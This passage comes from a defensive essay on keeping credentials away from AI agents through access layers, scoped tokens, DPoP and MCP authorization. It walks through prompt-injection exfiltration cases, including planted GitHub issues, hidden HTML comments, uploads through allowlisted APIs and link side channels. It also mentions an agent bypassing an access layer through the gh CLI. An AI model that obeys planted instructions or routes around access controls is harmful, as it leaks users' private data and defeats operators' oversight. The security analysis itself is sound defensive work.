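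A container or virtual machine separates the agent more thoroughly. fnox's developers recommend running untrusted agents in one that has no access to credential stores and can reach the network only through the proxy. The access layer runs outside it, so the agent can't inspect the layer's memory or files. If the agent needs to see the configuration or the templates, the operator can give it a read-only copy.

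The separation depends on what the operator shares with the container. People often share their home directory because it contains their projects and settings, but it also tends to contain cloud credentials, saved logins for command-line programs and their command history. Sharing a single project folder is much safer, although that folder may also contain a file of keys.

### Other routes to the service

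Suppose the operator has protected Earl's secrets completely, but the agent still has an ordinary shell. A user asks the agent to close an issue on GitHub. Earl has no template for closing issues, so the call fails. The agent then notices that GitHub's command-line program is installed and that the user is logged in, so it uses the program to close the issue.

An agent with an unrestricted shell can reach the service in other ways without breaking into anything, so the access layer's templates apply only when the agent chooses to use it. An instruction to use Earl is only text in the agent's context, and models often try another method when one fails.

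To bypass the access layer, an agent needs a network route to the service and, in most cases, a credential that works there, so the operator should remove both.

A program can bypass a proxy by ignoring the proxy settings and connecting directly, unless something else blocks it. fnox, for example, tells programs about its proxy through environment variables, which its documentation says they must honour. Whatever blocks direct connections has to be outside the agent's control, such as a firewall around the container that allows connections only to the proxy. An agent that does everything through Earl's templates only has to reach Earl, so it needs no general internet access.

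Coding agents are harder to confine because they download packages and code. If the operator allows a host for this purpose, the agent may also be able to use the host's other services. For example, an agent that can connect directly to GitHub to fetch code may also be able to publish there if it has a credential.

Leftover credentials are a risk even if all traffic must go through the proxy. If a request to an allowed host already contains a real token, many proxies will forward it because there is no placeholder to replace. An agent could therefore use an old GitHub token from a project file, with whatever permissions that token has. E2B's proxy prevents this for the headers it manages by overwriting whatever the sandbox sent.

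Operators who follow Earl's checklist for production use keep secrets in a keychain or secret manager and out of template files, environment variables and build logs. On an existing machine, someone also has to find old copies of the secrets. Deleting them may not be enough, since copies can survive in backups and in a project's version history. Revoking the old credential and issuing a new one to the access layer makes every old copy useless.

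An operator can test the setup from the agent's account or container. They can try to connect to the service without the proxy settings, and then through the proxy with each credential file they can find. If any attempt succeeds, the agent can still avoid the access layer.

### One program that holds every key

Keeping the access layer separate protects it from the agent, but it is still a valuable target for other attackers because it gathers credentials that might otherwise be spread across many machines. A proxy that replaces placeholders also decrypts the traffic, so an intruder could read emails, customer records and prompts as well as keys.

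According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, an intruder who took over a LiteLLM gateway would get secrets including the administrator's master key, the database password and the key of every model provider the gateway uses. The gateway encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the key that decrypts them is on the same machine. Keys in its configuration aren't encrypted. Obsidian found a series of faults that let an ordinary user take over the gateway, and LiteLLM finished fixing them in April 2026.

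Some operators leave the gateway open. The security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. The scan couldn't include gateways on private networks, so it doesn't show how common the problem is among all users.

Attackers reached LiteLLM's users twice in 2026 by tampering with the software. On 24 March, they published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* says these were available for about 40 minutes. Help Net Security reports that the security company Hudson Rock later examined a 153 GB archive of data stolen in that attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. A link to a domain doesn't mean that the attackers got into the company's systems.

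*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the October attack to a configuration file that LiteLLM published by mistake on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system whose agents proposed code changes on GitHub. Staff quickly noticed the mistake, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.

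On 10 October, an attacker used that key to enter the platform and steal the GitHub token the platform used to submit the agents' changes. The token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave full access to all its repositories. The attacker used it to run build jobs that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens. On 21 October, the attacker pointed LiteLLM's release system at a malicious copy of the code, then started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

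Hiding the token from the platform's agents would not have prevented this, because the attacker entered with the master key and took the token from the platform. Templates would not have helped either, since the stolen token worked outside the platform.

The malicious version was on PyPI for less than two hours, and container images with the same code were available for about two and a half hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The number of affected machines could be much lower, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials within hours. When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach connected to the release.

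The malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and browser logins, along with the login files of coding agents such as Codex and Claude. It also tried to extract stored credentials from the databases of LiteLLM gateways. According to Help Net Security, the researchers cautioned that this shows what the attacker wanted but doesn't prove that the attempt succeeded against any particular gateway.

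Pooling credentials partly makes up for this risk, because a team can protect one program better than dozens of laptops and can replace a leaked key in one place. But the team has to treat the access layer as one of its most sensitive systems. That means keeping it off the public internet where possible, reviewing its updates before installing them, and revoking its administrator key as soon as that key is exposed.

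Keeping fewer secrets in one place also helps. fnox loads only the secrets named in its rules, plus any others needed to fetch them, and stops its proxy when the agent's command ends. A company can run separate access layers for separate teams, so an intruder in one layer doesn't get every key.

Tokenizer doesn't store the secrets together, because the application keeps them encrypted. Each encrypted secret also specifies how the caller must prove its identity, so a stolen copy isn't enough to use Tokenizer. An intruder who copied only Tokenizer's decryption key would still need the encrypted secrets. An intruder who controlled Tokenizer while it was running could read each secret only when a request used it.

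## What can a misled agent do when every request is approved?

Suppose the access layer runs under its own account, the agent can reach services only through it, and people have reviewed every template. An attacker can still write a support ticket that misleads the agent into sending approved requests on the attacker's behalf.

The access layer can't distinguish a request the user wanted from one prompted by a stranger's text, because both look the same. Like Hardy's compiler, a misled agent is a confused deputy, and it has real permission to send any request the templates allow.

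Such misuse is also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call.

### Private data in a public pull request

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the problem using GitHub's official MCP server. The company, which sells security software for agents, set up an account with a public repository and several private ones. The researchers planted instructions in an issue in the public repository, where anyone could open one. They then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

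The agent read the planted issue and followed its instructions. It copied information from the private repositories into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository. Anyone could then read about the user's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America.

No credential leaked, and every tool worked as described. The account's owner was allowed to read the private files and open the pull request. Invariant Labs therefore argues that GitHub can't solve the problem by patching its server. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* also notes that everything in the attack worked as designed. The researchers used their own repositories and report no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often an agent would fall for it.

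In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the open-source developer Simon Willison describes a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Keeping the token from the agent removes none of the three. The agent can still reveal other private data, which the access layer often exists to let it read.

### Cases from 2026

GitHub Agentic Workflows keeps secrets out of the agent's container and holds back the agent's changes until the agent has finished. In July 2026, the security company Noma Security reported a leak, which it named GitLost, through the same product. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the affected workflow ran whenever someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could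 also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. Instructions hidden in a public issue made the agent put private data in its public comment.

The leak depended on that configuration. SecurityWeek describes the target as an organization with both public and private repositories, and a workflow that could read only the public ones would have had nothing private to reveal. But each permission seems reasonable on its own. An agent that answers bug reports has to post comments, and its answers may be better if it can read related private code.

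People other than researchers also plant such instructions. Microsoft (2026) observed injection attempts in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors. One attempt was in an HTML comment in an issue. Browsers don't display these comments, but they are part of the raw text that a model reads. These observations don't show how many agents complied.

Data can also leave through an approved host. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only listed hosts, including Anthropic's API, which the product needs. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a document with hidden instructions could make Claude upload a user's files to the attacker's account through that API. The files in the demonstration contained loan details and parts of social security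 numbers, and no step required the user's approval.

The attacker had included their own API key in the document. The request was going to an approved destination, so the egress proxy let it through, and the files ended up where the attacker could open them. PromptArmor demonstrated the leak with Claude Haiku and, in a different scenario, with the more resistant Opus 4.5. PromptArmor also says that the researcher Johann Rehberger had found the same weakness in Claude's chat product earlier, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

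Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is a "capability grant", because approving a host approves everything that anyone can do there, including uploading files to a stranger's account. Its fix is a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes requests to the API only if they carry the session token issued to that machine. A request template that kept the agent from changing the authentication would also have blocked this route, because the agent could not have substituted the attacker's key. Secret injection would have helped only if the injecting proxy overwrote or rejected credentials that the agent supplied.

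Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes similar cases. In January 2026, instructions injected through an email made Superhuman's mail assistant submit the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's Google Form. The assistant's interface was allowed to load images from a Google host, and forms on the same host could store data sent to them. Superhuman fixed the problem.

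In May, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork turned out to have a subtler flaw. It could send email to the user's own inbox without approval, and those emails could contain images from outside websites. Opening such an email could send those websites links for downloading the user's files.

### Does an injected instruction have "nowhere to land"?

The README for Earl 0.5.2 claims that an injected instruction in an API response "has nowhere to land" because the model doesn't read the part of the request that executes.

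If an issue contains instructions to send the GitHub token to another address, a misled agent can't follow them, because the request template has no parameter for the address. The agent also can't add a header or turn a search into a deletion, as long as the template's author avoided the faults that let a parameter's value change the rest of the request. An agent with an ordinary command line and a readable token could do all three, so the template provides considerable protection.

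The instruction arrived in a response, not in the template, and Earl returns responses to the model. Earl's security documentation says that, unlike in other agent frameworks, the caller receives "structured output". The structure makes little difference here, because an issue title inside a JSON field is still text that the model reads along with everything else in its context.

Suppose an agent has three templates. One lists the open issues in a public repository, another reads a file from a private repository, and the third is github.create_issue. A stranger opens an issue whose title or text contains an instruction. When the user asks for a summary of the open issues, the agent lists them and reads the instruction. It then follows the instruction by fetching the private file and creating a public issue with part of the file in its title. Earl sends three requests, each exactly matching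 its template.

The instruction has therefore affected which command the model chooses next and the values it supplies. It can also affect the agent's answer to the user, for instance by causing the agent to leave out an important bug.

Most of this is in Earl's security model, which treats every argument as untrusted and states that Earl controls what leaves it but not what the agent does with the result. The README's sentence is hard to reconcile with this unless "land" means only "change the template". A reader deciding whether to give an agent access to private data could easily take it to mean more.

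### Sixty routes through seventeen approved templates

The problem is harder to see when an agent has many templates. A company might give one agent 12 templates that read private data, such as customer orders, source files and support tickets, and 5 that write to places outsiders can read. Those 5 could open a public issue, comment on one, answer a customer, post in a forum and update a public page.

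The agent can follow any of the 12 private reads with any of the 5 public writes, so there are 60 possible routes from private data to an outside reader. A reviewer who checks the 17 templates individually may judge every one correctly and still miss these routes. For example, the order template only reads an order and the comment template only posts a comment. Neither leaks data by itself, but an agent can use both to post the order's contents in a public comment.

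The count grows quickly because every new template combines with all those on the other side. It also depends heavily on how the company divides the templates among agents:

| Arrangement | Possible routes |
|---|---|
| One agent with all 17 templates | 12 × 5 = 60 |
| One agent, after someone adds another private read | 13 × 5 = 65 |
| One agent, after someone removes a public write | 12 × 4 = 48 |
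| Two agents, one with 6 reads and 2 writes, the other with 6 reads and 3 writes | 12 + 18 = 30 |
| Two agents, one with all the private reads and the other with all the public writes | 0 |

The number of routes stays at zero only if the two agents can't pass text to each other, directly or through a shared folder or memory. If the reading agent writes reports that the publishing agent uses, the routes exist again, with an extra step.

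The count of sixty pairs doesn't measure risk, because some routes are nearly useless to an attacker, such as one from a template that returns only a number to one whose only parameter is a choice of three labels. On the other hand, the agent can gather data from several reads before it writes once. An attacker also needs a way to get instructions in front of the agent, which isn't difficult in this company because support tickets come from outsiders.

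Deciding which templates write publicly takes more care than the example suggests, because a command labeled "read" in Earl also sends data out. If a template searches an outside website for any text the agent supplies, Earl can treat it as a read and skip the confirmation, but the website's owner still receives that text.

Even a request with no free text can carry information. Willison describes a case from July 2026 in which Claude's web tool could open only existing links, not addresses that Claude had made up. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a website that let him recover a user's name, home city and employer from the links Claude chose to follow. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links found in the pages it had fetched. Similarly, a template parameter with a short list of permitted values still lets a misled agent send out a little data with each call, and the agent can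 make many calls.

### What changes when the repository is fixed

As long as github.create_issue accepts any owner and repository, an attacker could name their own repository, where the company might never notice the issue. Fixing the repository as acme/shop prevents this.

The number of remaining routes depends on who can read acme/shop. If the repository is private, outsiders can't see the issue, so the template no longer counts among the five public writes and the number of routes falls from 60 to 48. If it is public, the number stays at 60, because any of the 12 private reads can still supply the text of a title that everybody can see. Even then, the company gains something, because the leak now appears where its own staff watch and can clean it up, though perhaps not before someone has copied it.

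An agent that can look up salaries and create issues in acme/shop, the engineering team's private repository, can show the salaries to the engineers by putting them in an issue. If the company later makes the repository public, the old issues become public too, even though nobody has changed the template.

Fixing the destination also doesn't prevent false or unwanted content. An injected instruction can still make the agent report a bug that doesn't exist, open fifty issues, or copy the instruction into an issue that another agent will read. The template's author could restrict the issue title to a few fixed phrases, but then the template would be of little use for reporting bugs.

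### Rules about who may call what

Earl lets an operator separate private reads from public writes with a policy for each caller. This works when Earl runs as an MCP server over HTTP and callers identify themselves with a signed token. Each rule names callers, tools and modes, and either allows or denies matching calls. A denial overrides any permission, and Earl rejects calls that match no rule.

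With such rules, the agent that handles customer orders could have no public writes and the agent that answers public issues could have no private reads, while both use the same collection of templates. This is the arrangement with zero routes in the table, and it doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack.

This approach depends on being able to divide the work. A support agent has to read a customer's order and then write to the customer. The policy allows that agent to do both, and an injected instruction doesn't change which agent is calling. Earl's example rules also apply to each call separately, so they can't express a condition such as "no public comment after reading a private file".

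Invariant Labs proposes a rule that checks earlier calls and stops an agent if it tries to use a second repository in the same session. This would have prevented the leak in the company's demonstration, because the agent had to move from the public repository to the private ones. But the rule also stops an agent when a developer asks it to compare two repositories or copy a fix between them. It covers only repository tools, so an agent that can send email could still leak private data that way.

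### Why write confirmation becomes blanket approval

If a person is watching the terminal, Earl's confirmation prompt gives them a chance to stop a public issue that nobody requested. But the prompt in the documentation shows only the command's name and that it can write, not the repository or the issue's title. A person who expects the agent to report a bug would see the same prompt whether the title described the bug or contained a customer's address.

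When Earl runs as a local MCP server, it sends the approval prompt as a log message, and its developers acknowledge that most agents don't show these to users. The call then waits indefinitely for an answer. To get any write command to finish, the operator usually has to start Earl with the `--yes` option, which skips the prompt. Earl's developers describe this as the human having already decided to approve all writes for that session.

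Users can also easily get into the habit of passing `--yes`. The README uses it in the quick start even for a GitHub search, and recommends it for agents that call Earl through a shell before the MCP connection is ready. Those agents write the command, so they also supply the approval. Earl's developers recommend the HTTP server with per-caller rules for people who want real control over writes in MCP.

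Better approval prompts would solve only part of the problem, because people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. One of the company's published accounts puts the share of Claude Code prompts that users approve at roughly 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts it at 97%.

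A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

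Anthropic had a stake in these results because it used them to justify replacing most prompts with its own automatic classifier. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects, though the setting alone doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions. The test commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a leak through github.create_issue looks like a routine bug report, so people would probably catch fewer such leaks.

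Many users also turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks skipped. Claude Desktop, which Invariant Labs used in its demonstration, asks before each tool call by default, but the researchers note that many users choose "Always Allow".

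Users do reject requests when they are worth reviewing. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of those rejections must concern the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people read the plans. An operator who wants human review should therefore request approval rarely, and show the full text and destination of what the agent is about to publish.

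### Holding back writes until the agent has finished

GitHub's Agentic Workflows collects an agent's write requests in one place, where programs and people can check them. The agent runs with read-only permissions. To comment on an issue, it calls a tool that records the request in a file without changing anything on GitHub. After the agent has stopped, a separate job checks each request and carries out the ones that pass.

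The workflow's author decides which kinds of writes the agent may request and how many, such as at most three pull requests per run. GitHub also removes unwanted content such as web addresses and secrets. Another AI agent, which has no write permissions, checks the collected output for leaked credentials, malicious code and policy violations. According to GitHub, the workflow fails without publishing anything if that agent flags a problem.

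GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a draft dated 1 October, adds rules about destinations. By default, a comment goes to the issue that started the workflow, and GitHub takes the issue's number from the event, not from the agent. The agent can pick a different issue or write to another repository only if the workflow's author has explicitly allowed it. A preview mode shows what the agent would have done.

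These checks deal well with an agent that tries to flood a project with issues or publish a token, but they fit GitLost poorly. The workflow was supposed to post a comment, and it posted one in reply to the issue. The rule about other repositories restricts writing to them, but this agent only needed to read them. A filter that removes tokens and web addresses can also miss a paragraph of private text, which may contain neither.

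The examining agent might recognise private text, but it is a language model judging material that an attacker has influenced, so it can miss things. It also sees only the collected output and the workflow's original context, not the live state of the repositories. According to the specification, an agent that stays within all the configured limits may still produce content that looks legitimate but is inappropriate in context.

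Claude Code's classifier now checks whether the destination of a code upload or pull request is public, private or trusted before the action runs. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt. A search for injected instructions would have missed the problem, because there was no attacker and Claude had simply chosen the wrong destination for the report.

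### Tracking where data came from

A classifier estimates whether data belongs at a destination. Data-flow tracking tries to enforce it by attaching labels to data and checking them whenever information moves. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains how this works in Agentic Workflows. (GitHub Next is the company's research group.)

Every data item and every agent has two labels, each a set of tags. The secrecy label records which private sources the data came from. The integrity label records how far the project trusts it, based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has approved it. Code that a maintainer has merged ranks highest, and text from an unknown account ranks near the bottom. A component that understands GitHub assigns the labels, and a much simpler program compares the sets before it allows a read or write:

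| Action | Secrecy condition | Integrity condition |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads a resource | Resource's tags ⊆ agent's tags | Resource's tags ⊇ agent's required tags |
| Agent writes to a resource | Resource's tags ⊇ agent's tags | Resource's tags ⊆ agent's tags |

Suppose an agent may read the private repository acme/payroll, so the agent's secrecy label is {acme/payroll}. It can comment only on issues whose secrecy label includes acme/payroll. A public issue has an empty label because anyone may read it, so the program blocks the agent from commenting there. The program can do this without analyzing the comment or detecting whether the model has been misled.

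In the example with 60 routes, the company would label 17 templates instead of examining 60 pairs. Each private read would require a secrecy tag, and none of the five public destinations would have one. An agent cleared for any of the private data could not then use any of the public writes.

The integrity condition for reading acts earlier in the attack, by hiding untrusted text from the agent. GitHub enforces this condition. A workflow's author sets a minimum integrity level, and the agent sees nothing below it. If the minimum is "approved", the agent sees a stranger's issue only after a maintainer endorses it.

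But an agent that sorts incoming bug reports can't ignore strangers, so GitHub Next suggests a lower level for it, which admits outside contributors but excludes accounts with no history. An attacker could get around this by contributing something harmless first. A maintainer can also raise an issue's level with a label or a thumbs-up, but if they read the issue in a browser, they wouldn't have seen an HTML comment like the one Microsoft found. GitHub separately cleans up HTML tags in incoming text, which may catch some of these comments.

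The secrecy conditions would have addressed GitLost more directly, but GitHub was not enforcing them. As of June 2026, GitHub Next reported that the system tracked data from private repositories but did not yet prevent leaks. GitHub Next also listed leaks between repositories as something integrity filtering couldn't stop.

Enforcement can also block harmless answers. An agent that reads private code to answer a public question couldn't post its answer, even if it were only "fixed in the next release". Once a model has read several texts and written a new one, no program can reliably work out which of them contributed to which sentence, so a cautious system treats everything the agent writes as derived from everything it was allowed to read. A person, or a program the operator trusts for the purpose, has to release the harmless answers.

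CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, reduces this problem by tracking individual values. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A separate model, which can't call tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a date or an address. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it checks those records against the operator's policies.

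If a program reads a private file and a public release list, the interpreter can allow it to post a version number taken only from the list, but would block a post that included text from the file. Earl's templates could serve as the tools in such a system, but the model couldn't read each response and freely decide what to do next, as it does with Earl today. The operator would also have to write policies on which data may go where.

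CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, and attackers can exploit that assumption too. In a February 2026 test, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up work, but one step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 runs. A planner that trusts the user would put the same step in its program, and only a policy on the data or the destination could stop it. Anthropic concluded that the defence had to come from the agent's environment, through a network that blocks the outgoing request and a file system in which the agent can't read the credentials.

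## Would short-lived or narrowly scoped tokens do the same job?

Secret injection keeps a credential away from the agent but doesn't limit what the credential can do. An operator could instead give the agent a short-lived or narrowly scoped token and accept that it may leak. A thief could do little with a token that can only read one calendar for the next ten minutes.

A token can be limited by scope, audience and lifetime. Its scopes are named permissions, such as files:read, and the service refuses any operation they don't cover. Its audience is the service that should accept it, so a token for the calendar doesn't give access to the mailbox. Its lifetime determines when it stops working. Because services enforce these limits, they also restrict a thief who has copied the token, whereas a template restricts only requests that go through the access layer.

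### Trading a broad token for a narrow one

Under OAuth, an authorization server prompts the user for consent and issues the tokens. The *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* standard (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) describes how a program can trade a token it already has for another one.

In one example, a front-end service receives a request with a user's access token and needs data from a second service. The front end sends the user's token to the authorization server, proves its own identity with a name and a secret, and requests a new token for the second service's address. The server checks both credentials, applies its policy for that address and returns a token that expires after 60 seconds. The front end then calls the second service with this token instead of the user's.

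For an agent, a program outside the sandbox can take the front end's role. It keeps the user's broad token, exchanges it for a narrow one for each task that requires one, and gives the agent only the narrow token. It should request separate tokens for separate jobs, because a token grants every requested scope at every requested service. If an agent has to read mail and write to a calendar, a single token for both jobs would also let it write mail and read the calendar.

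If the agent leaks its narrow token, the thief doesn't get the broad one. But the new token in the example is still a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it at the second service for the rest of the minute. At ten requests a second, a program could copy 600 customer records in a full minute.

The protection also depends on who exchanges the tokens. An agent that does it itself must hold the broad token, and an injected instruction could make it reveal that token instead of the narrow one. Jones and colleagues warn that if the authorization server doesn't check who is asking, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

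The exchange doesn't cancel the original token, and cancelling the original later doesn't necessarily stop the tokens already issued from it. This hardly matters when an issued token lasts a minute, but it matters more when the token lasts an hour, as in another of the standard's examples.

### Tying a token to a key

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) addresses copied tokens. The client, the program that will use the token, creates a private key that it keeps and a matching public key that it can show to anyone. When it requests a token, it attaches a short signed message called a proof. The authorization server checks the signature and ties the token to the public key.

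The client signs a new proof for every later request, containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token (a short fingerprint computed from it). The service checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token and that the proof's details match the request. Someone who finds the token in a log file or an old conversation can't use it without the private key.

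DPoP doesn't help if the thief can take the key as well. An agent with a command line can read an ordinary key file as easily as a token. Some devices and programs sign on request without letting anyone copy the key, but a misled agent can still request signatures. Fett and colleagues discuss the same problem in a web browser, where malicious code inside an application can use the application's key. They consider it out of scope, because there is most likely no feasible defence at this level except keeping such code out.

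The proof also doesn't cover the request's query string or body, so it doesn't restrict what an agent writes in a public issue. DPoP therefore prevents someone else from using the token elsewhere, but the agent can still misuse it during the session.

An access layer could hold the key and sign the proofs. It would have to create a signature for each request, as NVIDIA's proxy does for AWS.

### What MCP requires

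MCP's current rules focus on a token's audience. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client requesting a token to name the MCP server where it intends to use the token. The server must check that the token was meant for it and "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens".

Under MCP's rules, a server that files issues on GitHub may not take a GitHub token from the client and forward it. The server must accept only tokens issued for itself and use a separate token to call GitHub.

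Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a client that holds a GitHub token can call GitHub directly and avoid any limits or checks in the MCP server. It also warns that the MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart, and that GitHub's logs may show the wrong caller for a request, which makes an incident harder to investigate. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use it at the others.

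The rule also makes MCP similar to secret injection. Since the MCP server has its own token for GitHub, the agent's side doesn't need one, and the server can act as the access layer. The agent's token works only on the MCP server, but it is an ordinary bearer token, so anyone who steals it could call the same tools until it expires.

These protections don't cover every MCP connection. Authorization is optional in MCP, and the rules apply only to servers that clients reach over HTTP. For servers that communicate through standard input and output, as many local ones do, the specification recommends taking credentials from the environment, where an agent's commands may find them. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds that audience binding works only if the authorization server supports it. WorkOS (2026), which sells authentication software, says that the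 audience request and the server's check are still widely omitted, although the request has been mandatory since June 2025.

In 2023, Fett and colleagues wrote that audience restrictions had proved too cumbersome for many deployments, and they considered it simpler and more robust to tie the token to a key. MCP requires audience restrictions but has clients send the token in a plain bearer header.

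**Scopes and lifetimes over a long task**

The MCP specification recommends starting with few scopes. If the agent then tries something its token doesn't permit, the server refuses and lists the scopes it needs, and the client can request a new token. The client should request the old scopes along with the new ones so that the agent keeps permissions it still needs. An agent that reads files in the morning and writes one in the afternoon therefore has both permissions for the rest of the day. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client requests all the scopes the server advertises because, according to the specification, a general-purpose client can't determine which ones matter.

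A short token lifetime also protects less when tasks are long. MCP recommends short-lived access tokens, but an agent that works for hours needs new ones, which it often gets with a refresh token that lasts much longer. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents the clearer rules on refresh tokens and added scopes as support for such long-running work. Anyone who steals the refresh token may be able to keep getting access tokens. For clients that can't keep a secret of their own, MCP therefore requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time the client uses it.

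### Can anyone predict what a narrow token allows?

Anthropic explained in April 2026 why it had moved credentials out of the sandbox. It argued that narrow scoping "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and that this assumption becomes less safe as Claude improves. It gave the example of an attacker who obtains tokens from the sandbox, starts new, unrestricted sessions and delegates work to those sessions.

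A service rejects operations outside a token's scope however capable the caller is, so a better model still can't write with a read-only token. But the person who chose the scopes may not have foreseen what the permitted operations can achieve together. In the October attack on LiteLLM, for example, a token that could only run build jobs might have been enough to collect more secrets, though someone could easily have considered it narrow.

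But the same worry applies to a token behind a proxy, because a capable model that can send authenticated requests can combine the permitted operations just as well without seeing the token. Anthropic's argument is a good reason not to rely on narrow scopes alone, but not a reason to leave the hidden token broad.

However, Kenney and colleagues, whose own product hides credentials, point out that hiding a credential doesn't change what the service permits: "a valid token with write authority remains a valid token with write authority." They therefore expect hiding credentials to do little about connections with excessive permissions. They recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, and tokens for individual users instead of shared administrator tokens.

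The LiteLLM case also supports using short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens. The platform needed its GitHub token only to submit agents' proposed changes, and a token restricted to that purpose would have given the attacker much less access. The attacker entered with a master key 136 days after LiteLLM had published it by mistake, so a 90-day expiry would have made the key useless by then.

### Four combinations

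In this table, a broad token allows everything on an account and lasts until someone cancels it. A narrow token allows a few operations at one service and expires within an hour. All four tokens are bearer tokens. The lower two rows assume that the agent can't reach the access layer's storage and that the access layer only injects the token and doesn't use request templates.

| Token and holder | Theft through the agent | Replay of a stolen copy | Misuse during the session | Revocation |
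|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, agent | Possible | Everything on the account, until cancelled | Everything on the account | Urgent after a leak, and stops every program that shares the token |
| Narrow, agent | Possible | A few operations, for up to an hour | A few operations | Often unnecessary, because the token expires |
| Broad, access layer | Only if a response or log exposes the token | Everything on the account, until cancelled | Everything the account permits at approved hosts | Operator can cut off the agent at once, but a leaked copy still works until cancelled |
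| Narrow, access layer | Only if a response or log exposes the token | A few operations, for up to an hour | A few operations | Operator can cut off the agent at once, and a leaked copy soon expires |

With DPoP, a stolen token would be useless in all four rows unless the thief also had the private key or could get signatures from whoever held it.

The two middle rows reduce different risks. A narrow token held by the agent can leak, but neither a thief nor the agent can do much with it. A broad token hidden from the agent is much harder to steal, but a misled agent can still use it to delete a repository if the access layer allows the request.

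A short lifetime mainly limits how long a token is useful to someone who copies it out of the session. If the program around the agent keeps renewing the token, a misled agent can keep using it for as long as the session lasts. Expiry is valuable for leaked copies because people are slow to cancel leaked credentials, as GitGuardian's retest of old ones showed.

If an operator can either narrow a token or hide it from the agent, but not both, narrowing helps more when the main danger is that the agent deletes or publishes something. If the service offers only one key with full access, which is common for simple API keys, the operator has to hide it. Where the service offers both scopes and short lifetimes, an access layer can hold narrow tokens without any change to the agent.

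### Where permissions are too coarse

A token can be only as narrow as the service allows. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), an individual's proposal to the IETF, which publishes the OAuth standards, describes OAuth scopes as coarse. An agent may need to read only one file, while the available scope covers all of Google Drive.

GitHub allows narrower tokens than many services do, since it can restrict a token to the issues of one repository. But permission to create issues there also covers editing and closing them. An operator who wants the agent only to report bugs can set that limit with the github.create_issue template, which only creates issues, but not with the token.

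A narrow token also protects against mistakes in the template. If Earl holds a token for only acme/shop, the agent can't reach another repository even if a badly written template lets it change the address.

### Proposals for agent credentials in 2026

Several proposals combine short-lived or narrowly scoped tokens with an access layer. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so a draft isn't a standard or evidence that services will adopt it.

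*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes a broker that holds the real long-lived credentials and gives the agent short-lived, narrowly scoped substitutes. The agent can leak a substitute but not the original. The draft is dated March 2026 and was set to expire on 30 September.

*Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, from July, combines token exchange and DPoP with more detailed permissions and a way for an agent's program to request the user's approval. It also points out that no existing standard defines how an agent can use a credential, without receiving it, at a service that doesn't support delegation. Secret injection products already make this possible, each in its own way.

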